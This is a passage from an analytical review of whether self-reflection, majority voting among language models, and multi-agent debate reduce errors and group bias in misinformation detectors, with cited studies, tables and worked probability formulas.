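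The researchers used both kinds of explanation to train a smaller detector, then trained a final version that sees only the news text. On PolitiFact statements, the final version was right 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for Llama 3 alone and 82.5 percent for a standard small model trained on the same data. It wrongly labelled 21 percent of true items as fake, compared with 36 percent for Llama 3 and 24 percent for the standard small model.

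These results don't show whether a detector can correct itself. The reflection took place before training, with the correct label in the prompt, and the final detector doesn't reflect on new items. *RoE-FND* (2025) also relies on known answers. Its "reflector" compares a wrong analysis with a correct one and stores the lesson for later cases.

Zhang, Feng and their colleagues reported accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but no measure of fairness between groups of speakers. Accuracy can't substitute for one, because overall errors can fall while the gap between groups grows. Suppose a detector rejects 20 percent of women's true claims and 10 percent of men's, and self-reflection lowers these rates to 18 and 4 percent. If women and men make equal numbers of true claims, the overall false positive rate falls from 15 to 11 percent, but the gap between women and men grows from 10 to 14 points.

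No published study seems to have measured whether reflection reduces directional bias in verdicts on claims. A direct test would use counterfactual pairs and compare four versions of a detector:

- the ordinary detector
- one with the definition of bias in its first prompt
- one that answers twice without any mention of bias
- one that goes through the full reflection loop

The third version is necessary because a second attempt changes some verdicts anyway, as Lai found when rerunning an unchanged prompt.

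The test would also need to measure the direction of the flips. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated self-correction makes models less uncertain until their performance settles. A detector's flip rate could therefore fall while its remaining errors still went mostly against one group.

### Can a model find its own errors?

The main objection to self-reflection is that the model critiques its answer using the same knowledge and associations that produced it. If the model associates women with exaggeration, it may accept "she exaggerates" as a valid reason when it reviews its verdict.

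Some of Borah and Mihalcea's agents identified specific stereotypes in their lists. Others gave generic replies, such as saying there was no bias because the assignment represented both genders equally. That reply repeats the wording of the prompt and is useful only if someone checks it against the list. A misinformation detector could just as easily reply that it had considered only the evidence.

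Huang and colleagues tested the objection on reasoning problems by asking models to review their answers and try again without outside information. For comparison, they ran a version that used the correct answers to stop the model from revising an answer that was already right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | First answer | After one review | With known answers |
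|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 85.5 |

Self-correction looked successful only when the researchers already knew the answers. Otherwise, the models often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Let *a* be a model's initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that a review repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

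*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

so a review helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *as*. A model that is right half the time benefits whenever it repairs a larger share than it spoils. At 90 percent accuracy, *r* must be more than nine times *s*, because there are nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one to repair. The better the detector, the more selective its critique has to be.

A model can also miss an error that it would notice in someone else's text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is

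1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error but only 28 percent of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average for 14 open models was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't do so without a prompt.

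Most of these errors were planted, and some were as obvious as a wrong sum. Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Telling a detector that someone else wrote its verdict may therefore help, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, but would probably leave most errors uncorrected.

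Hiding the author's name doesn't remove a model's preference for its own answers either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, even with the names hidden. Revealing the names slightly reduced this preference. Models also favoured answers from their own family about as much as their own, so using a related model as the critic may not solve the problem.

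*UDA* (2025) found that some models underrate their own answers, and that self-preference ranged from −38 to +90 percent on one dataset. In models that do prefer their own answers, reflection may strengthen the preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier research in which repeated self-refinement made answers more fluent but also reinforced the model's preference for them.

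### Better answers without better recognition

Models sometimes give less biased answers without becoming better at recognising bias. Liu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on BBQ questions whose correct answer was always "unknown". An instruction to avoid stereotypes raised the share of correct answers on gender identity from 79 to 92 percent, and written reasoning raised it to 99 percent. The researchers then asked the model which group in each question was the target of the stereotype. For four of the six kinds of bias, it did worse at this after self-correction than before.

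On these questions, a model can get a perfect score by answering "unknown" every time. Ganguli and colleagues ruled this out for their own models by showing that accuracy stayed high when they added information that settled the question. A detector needs the same check, because it could appear unbiased by answering "not enough information" whenever a prompt mentions prejudice.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, looked for changes inside four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They described a person using twelve traits, such as race, age and education, and measured how pleasant each model's internal representation of the word "person" was. They changed the traits and calculated how much this pleasantness varied, assuming that a fair model would show little variation.

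Asking the models to review their understanding for stereotypes reduced the overall variation by 73 to 88 percent, depending on the model. But some individual biases grew in every model, which a single average would have hidden. The results concern the models' internal associations, which may not affect their verdicts.

### Reasoning models

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are better at self-correction. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning greatly reduced Claude Opus 4.1's stereotyped associations, but the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes research in which step-by-step reasoning amplified social bias. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that bias can build up during reasoning, but that switching the reasoning off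 makes the models perform worse. *Med-REFL* (2025) cites a finding that the reflections of reasoning models mostly confirm their first answer.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, tested self-correction on six fairness tests and two tests of general ability. It lowered the average score of all four models they tried. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 70.4 to 63.7 and Qwen3-8B from 77.5 to 64.0. Results on individual tests varied, and the other two models improved on one of them.

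In another experiment, Feng and colleagues forced the models to begin their reasoning with a stereotype, such as that a chief executive should be a man because the job requires dominance. In 12 to 33 percent of cases, the model then wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But", which suggests that it had noticed a problem. It usually went on to justify the stereotype anyway, so the ability to notice a bias is evidently separate from the ability to correct it.

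They next trained Qwen3-8B to do both tasks, answering without bias and correcting a biased answer. The first stage of training minimised

*L* = −log P(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log P(*y*⁺ | *x*, *y*⁻, *t*)

where *x* is the question, *y*⁺ an unbiased answer, *y*⁻ a biased answer and *t* an instruction to correct it. The first term rewards the model for giving the unbiased answer directly, and the second rewards it for reaching that answer after seeing the biased one.

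This stage raised the average score from 77.5 to 80.6, and self-correction then raised it to 80.9. After further training, the scores were 81.7 without self-correction and 82.1 with it. Training accounted for most of the gain, as fine-tuning did in Borah and Mihalcea's combined treatment. Here, it also turned self-correction from harmful to slightly helpful. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much larger current models may behave differently.

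### When self-correction works

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, argue that the success of self-correction depends on the task. They tested five models on logic puzzles that ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction removed an average of 66 percent of the errors, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1 percent of cases. On harder tests of reasoning and expert knowledge, the rate of right answers changed to wrong ones reached 13.25 percent.

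Across a varied set of reasoning tasks, self-correction tended to help more when answers were easier to check, as rated by two other language models (correlation 0.65). The strongest model, Gemini Pro, usually gained less than the others, partly because it had fewer errors to correct. In a word game without a single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue about 99 percent of the time and scored worse.

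A detector can check some parts of its own verdict. If the prompt includes the city's traffic counts, the model can recalculate the fall in traffic and compare it with the claimed fifth. Reflection could then correct a wrongly rejected claim without anyone deciding whether prejudice caused the error. But the model can't check whether it would have accepted the claim from a man, because that would need a separate run with a different speaker.

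Outside feedback can make self-correction more reliable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found steadier improvement when models could consult external resources. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, comments from another model improved Mistral's results more than the simple instruction to avoid stereotypes did, on every kind of bias tested. Combining the two didn't always help further, and on questions about religion Mistral gave fewer correct answers with both than with either alone.

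## Voting among models and the problem of shared errors

Self-reflection works only if a model can recognise its own mistake. Voting can correct a mistake even when the model that made it can't recognise it, as long as most of the voters don't make the same mistake.

### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose three voters each judge 80 percent of claims correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2 percent of claims, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 percent. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. For an odd number *N* of voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

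Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *N*/2

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *N*. Fifteen voters who are each right 70 percent of the time reach 95 percent together. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. It also works in reverse. If each voter has only a 30 percent chance of judging a claim correctly, the majority of fifteen will be right 5 percent of the time.

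Language models rarely make unrelated mistakes, because they learn from much the same text. The *error correlation*, ρ, is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same claims. The effective number of voters is

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Five models with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent voters. Ten such models count as about 1.6, and adding more can never raise the count above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

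The formula describes how much random error remains in an average. If one voter's error has variance σ², the average of *N* correlated errors has variance σ²/*N*ₑ. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that this is exact only if all the voters' errors have the same variance. The formula doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, so it is best used to measure how much independent evidence a panel contains.

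### Repeated runs of one model

Fifteen runs of one model are much less useful than fifteen independent voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open models on mathematics and knowledge questions, with up to 30 copies of a model voting. Going from 2 copies to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. The average correlation between copies was 0.78, so even an unlimited number would count as only about 1.3 independent voters.

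Adding more runs makes a majority vote more likely to return the answer the model gives most often. If a detector labels the tram claim false in 70 percent of single runs, a majority vote over fifteen runs will label it false 95 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is false.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also proved a limit on what voting can achieve when each answer is either right or wrong. If *p* is the model's average accuracy, voting can change it by at most 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ), however many runs are used. For a detector with two labels, this limit equals the noise floor. If two runs of such a detector give different labels on 10 percent of claims, voting can therefore raise its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The models in the experiment usually gained much less, between 11 and 21 percent of the limit on average.

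The two models that reasoned before answering gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting among 30 copies, while the others changed by a point at most. The reasoning models' answers varied more between runs, so voting could cancel more of their errors. A detector that writes out its reasoning may likewise benefit more from repeated runs than one that answers in a single word.

### Less instability, but sometimes more bias

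Voting can make a model's verdicts more stable while widening a directional bias. Suppose a model labels a borderline claim false 55 percent of the time when the speaker is a woman and 45 percent when the speaker is a man. A majority vote over 15 runs labels it false about 65 percent of the time for the woman and 35 percent for the man, which widens the gap from 10 points to about 31. With 101 runs, the gap would be about 69 points.

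This happens because voting moves any probability above one half towards 1 and any probability below it towards 0. The next table applies the same calculation to other claims, assuming independent runs.

| Chance of "false" (woman, man) | Gap, one run | Gap, vote of 15 | Flip rate, one run | Flip rate, vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13%, 13% | 0 | 0 | 22.6% | below 0.1% |
| 20%, 10% | 10 points | 0.4 points | 26.0% | 0.4% |
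| 40%, 30% | 10 points | 16.3 points | 46.0% | 24.2% |
| 55%, 45% | 10 points | 30.7 points | 50.5% | 54.7% |

When the flips are only noise, as in the top row, voting removes nearly all of them. It doesn't help with a claim on which the model is evenly split, because the majority verdict is then as random as a single verdict.

Voting also removes bias from claims on which the model strongly favours one verdict. When the rates of "false" verdicts are 20 and 10 percent, fifteen runs almost never produce a majority for "false". But at 40 and 30 percent, the flip rate falls by almost half while the gap grows from 10 to 16 points. Someone who looked only at flip rates would conclude that voting had made this detector fairer. Increasing the vote to 101 runs would shrink this gap to about 2 points but further widen the gap at 55 and 45 percent.

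Whether voting makes a detector fairer overall therefore depends on how many claims are close to an even split. Chalehchaleh and colleagues could find out for their six models by comparing the majority verdict from their five runs with the verdicts from single runs.

A panel of different models can also protect against flips. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a vote stays the same if a majority of the members share one verdict and keep it when the input changes. If three of five models reject the tram claim for both the councilwoman and a councilman, the other two can't change the result. This guarantees consistency but not accuracy, since the three models may be wrong both times.

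### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of models' errors, used two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. In the 71-model collection, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In the 349-model collection, models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

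Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes, and replacing weak models with stronger ones can make the remaining mistakes more alike.

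Random guessing is a low standard for comparison because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would often choose the same one. Measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong is also useless for detectors that answer only true or false, since their wrong answers always match. For these detectors, the useful measure is how often both models are wrong about the same claims.

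Pavlíček and colleagues use such a measure to compare their fact-checking procedures. They calculate the share of claims on which two procedures are both right or both wrong, then compare it with the share expected from their accuracies alone. Two detectors that err independently and are each right 90 percent of the time would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of claims, so high agreement between accurate detectors is not evidence of shared errors.

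In Lai's test of misinformation detection on real entertainment news, the overlap between DeepSeek's and GPT-5.2's errors implies an error correlation of 0.38, so the two models together count as about 1.5 independent voters. This estimate covers only false positives on one kind of news.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found almost the same correlation, 0.39, in a task similar to comparing a claim with evidence. Nine models from seven families decided whether one short text supported another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters, and their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. On two related datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

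Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time, while nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when they agreed. On the texts that every model got wrong, about half of the errors came from labelling a text contradictory when most people had not. A detector with this tendency would reject claims that the evidence doesn't contradict, and adding more models that share the tendency would not correct it.

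Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many texts on which people disagreed. Adjusting for the level of human disagreement explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, though it can't show whether the people or the models read a given text correctly.

### When a vote beats its best member

A panel of models can be less accurate than some of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 percent. Three other models also beat the vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

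Shared errors are the main reason the vote did so badly. The models' average accuracy was about 75 percent, and a vote among fifteen models with that accuracy and independent errors would have been right on about 98 percent of the questions. The weaker models, some of them right less than 60 percent of the time, also pulled the vote down.

Some of those errors came from missing information. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the prompt didn't include or on a court ruling too recent for the models to know. Fact-checking without search has the same problem with new events. If no model has seen the city's traffic counts, asking fifteen of them won't supply the figures.

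Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't recover it. This figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because at least one of fifteen random guessers choosing among four options would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

Results in other studies are closer, and a few favour voting. In a medical test in *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among twelve models scored 88.0 percent and cost ten times as much as the best single model, which scored 88.3. Even the best committee of four, chosen using the correct answers, reached only 89.4 percent. In another medical study, *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), a vote among three models scored 78.9 percent and the best single model 77.7. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels for online shops with a panel of 21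 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent voters, yet it beat every individual judge.

Correlated errors limit the benefit of voting but do not always cancel it. Voting also helps when nobody knows which model is best. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, a panel of five models of similar size scored 7.8 points above its average member but 2.5 points below its strongest. A developer with enough fact-checked claims to identify the strongest model may do better using that model alone.

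### Headlines about race and gender

*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) measured both error similarity and group bias in models judging news headlines. The researchers asked 18 models from 2024 to rate how likely each headline was to be true on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to values from 0 to 1. Half the headlines were genuine, and the rest had been altered by swapping two groups. For example, "Men more likely than women to say they are financially better off" became a claim that women were more likely to say so. Other headlines compared white with African American people, or older with younger people. The researchers already had human participants' ratings of the same headlines.

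The models were right 61 percent of the time on average and the people 55 percent, but the models' errors were much more alike. Abels and Lenaerts measured this similarity with the *Q*-statistic, which is 0 when two classifiers' errors are unrelated and 1 when one of them never fails unless the other does too. It averaged 0.86 among models and 0.39 among people. If every member had its group's average accuracy, these values would correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.56 and 0.20. Eight models would then be equivalent to about 1.6 independent voters, and eight people to about 3.3.

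Almost all the models rated headlines with good news about white people higher than those with good news about Black people. The gap in the eight-model average was 0.24 for genuine headlines, nearly a full step on the five-point scale, and 0.14 for altered ones. Fewer than half the models showed a significant gender bias, mostly in favour of women.

The genuine good news about white people may have covered more believable topics, but swapping the groups moves each topic to the other side of the comparison, so the mean of the two racial gaps, 0.19, should be free of this effect. A model could also be using accurate knowledge of average differences in wealth or health, which the study can't separate from prejudice. Whether the cause is prejudice or such knowledge, the bias concerns who the claim is about, not who made it.

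Averaging models' ratings does not increase their average bias, because the gap in an average rating is the average of the members' gaps. Abels and Lenaerts write that averaging "often amplifies shared biases", citing altered headlines on which only a minority of models showed a significant gender bias but the models' average did. In their published figures, however, the mean of the individual gaps on those headlines is 0.11 in favour of women, and the gap in the combined ratings is also 0.11. Averaging removed random variation, which made the same gap easier to detect. A true-or-false vote can widen a gap, as it does for the borderline claim above.

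They then added people to the panels. The next table compares groups of eight, using the models with the highest scores on a general knowledge test. "Learned weights" means an algorithm gave each member separate weights for headlines about age, race and gender, based on other headlines with known answers.

| Members | Method | Accuracy | Racial gap, genuine | Racial gap, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
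| Models | Simple average | 65.4% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| People | Simple average | 61.1% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Both | Simple average | 67.8% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Models | Learned weights | 75.2% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| People | Learned weights | 74.9% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Both | Learned weights | 81.3% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Adding people to a simple average improved accuracy slightly but hardly changed the racial gap. The people had the same bias as the models, so their ratings couldn't cancel it. With learned weights, the mixed group had the highest accuracy and the smallest gaps, which were no longer statistically significant. The weights could favour members who judged a particular kind of headline well, and the mixed group had more varied members.

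The published accuracies are consistent with a set of only 240 headlines, so a small remaining bias would be hard to detect. The method also needs checked examples of each kind of headline, and weights learned from headlines about race may not work for claims about taxes or vaccines. Simply adding a human reviewer to a panel of models is therefore unlikely to produce the same improvement.

### Choosing voters that differ

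If errors were independent, the best panel would consist of the most accurate models. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved this for true-or-false questions and then examined correlated errors. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen.

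On medical questions, the selection method began with two OpenAI models, then added Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This panel of five got 16.3 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 17.0 percent for the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. A rival method that penalised similar answers more heavily chose GPT-4.1 Nano, which was right only 67 percent of the time. The rival method's error rate levelled off at about 17.3 percent. Weak models often differ from the rest because they make mistakes that no other model makes, so diversity is useful only among models that are accurate enough.

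Even the best way of combining answers can't remove errors that come from a shared difficulty. In Turkmen and colleagues' mathematical model, each voter is right with probability *α*, and the voters' underlying scores have a correlation of *r*. The error rate of an unlimited panel is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*) / √*r*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *α* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.6, the error rate falls from 20 percent for one model to about 14 percent and stays there. This *r* describes the hidden scores that determine whether each model fails, and it is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.

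Choosing models from different families usually reduces shared errors, but not always. The judges in *SynthAVE* had an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained their shared errors well. Developers therefore need to measure how correlated the models' errors are on claims like the ones the detector will judge.

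A panel of models chosen for accuracy may still be biased. To reduce a gender gap, it would need models whose biases go in different directions. Of the six models Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested, some favoured men and others favoured women, so the average gap was only 0.9 points in favour of women, compared with 2.3 for the largest single gap. The gap in a majority vote could differ from this average. Nationality bias would be harder to reduce this way, because all four models in Germani and Spitale's experiment gave lower ratings to statements attributed to a Chinese author, even though the models came from four companies in three countries.

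Another option is to compare the voters' reasons instead of counting their votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the step at which several solutions diverge and has another model judge which branch is better supported. It beat majority voting by about 3 points on average in mathematics and knowledge tests. In school mathematics, it recovered the right answer 65 percent of the time when a minority was right and the majority wrong. For the tram claim, such a system could favor one voter that cites the traffic counts over four that rely on a headline. But the judging model could share the majority's bias.

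### Which groups benefit

No published study seems to report how voting among misinformation detectors changes false positives for different groups of speakers or sources. Abels and Lenaerts come closest, but the groups in their study are the people the headlines are about, rather than the speakers or sources.

Earlier studies of neural networks other than language models conflict on which groups benefit most from combining models. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) found that accuracy improved most for minority groups, even when all the networks had the same design and training data. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that the group already at an advantage often gained most. It explains that the networks' predictions vary more for some groups than for others, and that combining them helps most where they vary. If the same applies to misinformation detectors, voting would help women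 less when all the models share a stereotype than when their errors about women differ from model to model.

A platform could also use a panel of models to decide which claims a person should check. In an undated study, Lenz Research gave five leading models 997 claims submitted by users, with five possible labels from "true" to "false". On 63 percent of the claims, at least one model dissented or no label had a majority. On 23 percent, at least two models were two or more labels apart. Sending every split decision to a fact-checker would create a lot of work. It would also miss shared errors, because a true claim that all five models rejected out of a common bias would not be sent for review.

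## Debate among agents

Unlike models in a vote, agents in a debate read one another's arguments and may change their verdicts, so their errors don't stay independent even if they started that way. One agent can correct the whole group by finding the city's traffic counts, or mislead it by calling the councilwoman a boaster.

In the earlier example, three independent voters are each right on 80 percent of claims, and their majority is right on 89.6 percent. If a debate among them always ends with the majority's first answer, it is exactly as accurate as the vote but takes more computation. To do better, a lone agent with the right verdict must sometimes persuade the two that are wrong. Only one agent is right on 9.6 percent of claims, while only one is wrong on 38.4 percent. The debate therefore beats the vote only if a lone agent is more than four times as likely to persuade the other two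 when it is right as when it is wrong.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that debate makes agents more accurate. It models an agent's belief as an urn of balls. An agent that is 60 percent sure of a claim has three balls marked "true" and two marked "false", and adds a matching ball for each answer it hears. If the other agents are also 60 percent likely to answer "true", the expected share of "true" balls after one more answer is (3 + 0.6) / 6, which is still 60 percent. In this model, debate changes individual beliefs but on average brings them no closer to the truth. The paper's experiments also found almost no trend over the rounds.

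This calculation gives every answer equal weight and ignores the quality of the arguments. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that accuracy does rise on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. More varied first answers also help because at least one is more likely to be correct. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) adds that debate can change the correlation between agents even when their average accuracy stays the same, so agreement among five agents is weaker evidence after a debate than before it.

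### From claim to verdict

Han and colleagues built their debate system, ED2D, on GPT-4o. Four agents defend the claim and four attack it, all with expert profiles that suit the claim's subject. The two teams make opening statements, rebut each other, debate freely and sum up. For the free debate, the system selects up to five names or concepts from the claim, looks them up on Wikipedia and sorts the passages into supporting, refuting and neutral ones. For the tram claim, it might find an article on the tram line but probably not the traffic counts.

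The judges then divide seven points between the teams on each of five criteria: factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics. Because seven is odd, the teams can't tie, and the system has to label every claim real or fake. Only factuality is directly about the facts. Suppose the team defending the tram claim wins on factuality by 5 to 2 but loses each of the other four criteria by 3 to 4. If all five count equally, it loses by 17 to 18 and the system labels the claim fake. The team could lose the deciding point under source reliability because the site's owner is foreign.

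Han and colleagues tested the system on 448 claims that Snopes had checked in the first half of 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Method | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Self-reflection | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| Debate between two agents | 68.5 | 70.7 |
| Five-stage debate between teams | 74.1 | 77.9 |

Once the model had evidence, a simple debate was only 1.3 points better than a single answer. The five-stage debate added another 7.2 points, but it used many more model calls, and the comparison didn't include a vote with the same number of calls. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned, was right 75.3 percent of the time without any search.

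ED2D wrongly rejected 50 of the 196 true claims. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o wrongly rejected 87 when it answered once per claim without search, so ED2D did considerably better. But Han and colleagues don't report who made the 50 claims ED2D rejected, and they didn't test whether changing a claim's speaker or source would change the verdict.

A debate transcript can also make an error more damaging. Participants who saw no explanation judged 68.8 percent of a set of true claims correctly, compared with 52.0 percent for those who read ED2D's mistaken case against the same claims. Participants who read both ED2D's case and the Snopes article judged 75.6 percent correctly, compared with 82.8 percent for those who read only the article. Each condition had only 25 participants, but the differences are large. If a detector's false positives fell mainly on one group of speakers,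 persuasive transcripts would harm that group more.

### The same budget spent on a vote

Pavlíček and colleagues gave each procedure the same evidence on 300 real claims, a comparison missing from the ED2D experiment. A single call to Qwen 3.5 9B judged 186 claims correctly, a vote of five judged 196, and their Tribunal judged 164, although the Tribunal used nearly as many tokens as the vote.

The Tribunal scored lower mainly because it gave no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had judged correctly. When it gave a verdict, it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the single judge. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it had one and the single judge's otherwise gave 195 correct verdicts, about the same as the vote. The sample put the Tribunal at a disadvantage, because "conflicting evidence" was the right answer for 45 claims and the Tribunal's rules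 almost never allow that verdict.

Giving the agents different roles also didn't guarantee that they would make different errors. In an earlier test on 100 claims, one model filled every role, and the Tribunal got 22 verdicts wrong, all on claims that the single judge also got wrong. In the later study, using an auditor from another model family didn't make the verdicts more reliable.

The Tribunal is not a full debate, since the agents proposing evidence never answer each other. But the tendency to avoid a decision also occurs in full debates. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a fact-checking system whose moderator defaulted to neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive, until its developers fine-tuned it.

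### How a stereotype spreads

None of these experiments followed bias through a discussion. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* did, though with questions about stereotypes in place of claims to check. One question asks who got drunk at an office outing, and the right answer is always that nobody can tell. Four agents answered alone and then revised their answers over several rounds, with instructions to cooperate, debate or compete. The study used three measures:

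- *Emergence* is the share of conversations in which a stereotyped answer first appears in a given round.
- *Propagation* is the share of agents that switch to a stereotyped answer someone has already given, out of all those that could switch.
- *Amplification* is the number of agents with a stereotyped answer in a given round divided by the number at the start.

In the most extreme cases, emergence reached about 70 percent, propagation exceeded 80 percent and amplification was more than threefold. Emergence and propagation peaked in the first exchange, and bias seldom fell much afterwards. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found the same timing in debates among models that evaluate answers, where bias rose significantly in the first round and showed little sign of recovery later.

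The agents' identities strongly affected the results. The next table shows the percentage of conversations that ended without any stereotyped answer, for GPT-4.1 Mini on one of the three datasets.

| Agents represent | Alone | Cooperating | Debating | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two groups in the question | 86.4 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 26.7 |
| Other social groups | 91.7 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 71.8 |
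| No group | 93.1 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 |

Debate did almost no harm when the agents had no group identities. Even in the top row, the fall from 86.4 to 77.6 percent isn't evidence that debating made individual agents more biased, because a team passes only if all four agents avoid the stereotype. If four independent agents each avoided it 86.4 percent of the time, all four would do so only 55.7 percent of the time. The result for competition is too low for this requirement to explain.

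Teams of competing agents ended with the most stereotyped answers in almost every setting, yet competition reduced amplification in the GPT and Llama teams. One reason is that competing agents defended their own group's stereotypes and so were less likely to adopt a rival's. They may also have started out more biased, because the first prompt already named the type of discussion. That would leave less room for amplification. If two of four agents are biased at the start, only two more can become biased, compared with three if only one is biased.

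With Qwen 2.5 7B, amplification was strongest under competition, at a factor of more than three. Among four agents, this is possible only if fewer than a third of the first answers were stereotyped on average. Qwen's agents must therefore have started out fairly neutral and given more stereotyped answers after reading the others' answers. The paper doesn't explain why Qwen reacted differently. Developers can't assume that an instruction that reduces amplification in one model will do so in another.

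Agents that saw fewer of the others' answers were less biased. When five Llama 70B agents could all read each other's answers, 70.7 percent of conversations ended without a stereotype, compared with 83.9 percent when the agents were arranged in a chain and could read only their neighbours' answers.

### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains such shifts with a model from the physics of magnets, in which each particle tends to align with its neighbours. For a choice between two options, a simplified version is

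*m*′ = tanh((*cm* + *b*) / *T*)

where *m* is the group's average answer, from −1 if every agent picks one option to 1 if every agent picks the other, and *m*′ is the average in the next round. The pull of the other agents, *c*, grows with each agent's tendency to conform and with the number of answers it sees. The agents' own lean is *b*, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random their answers are.

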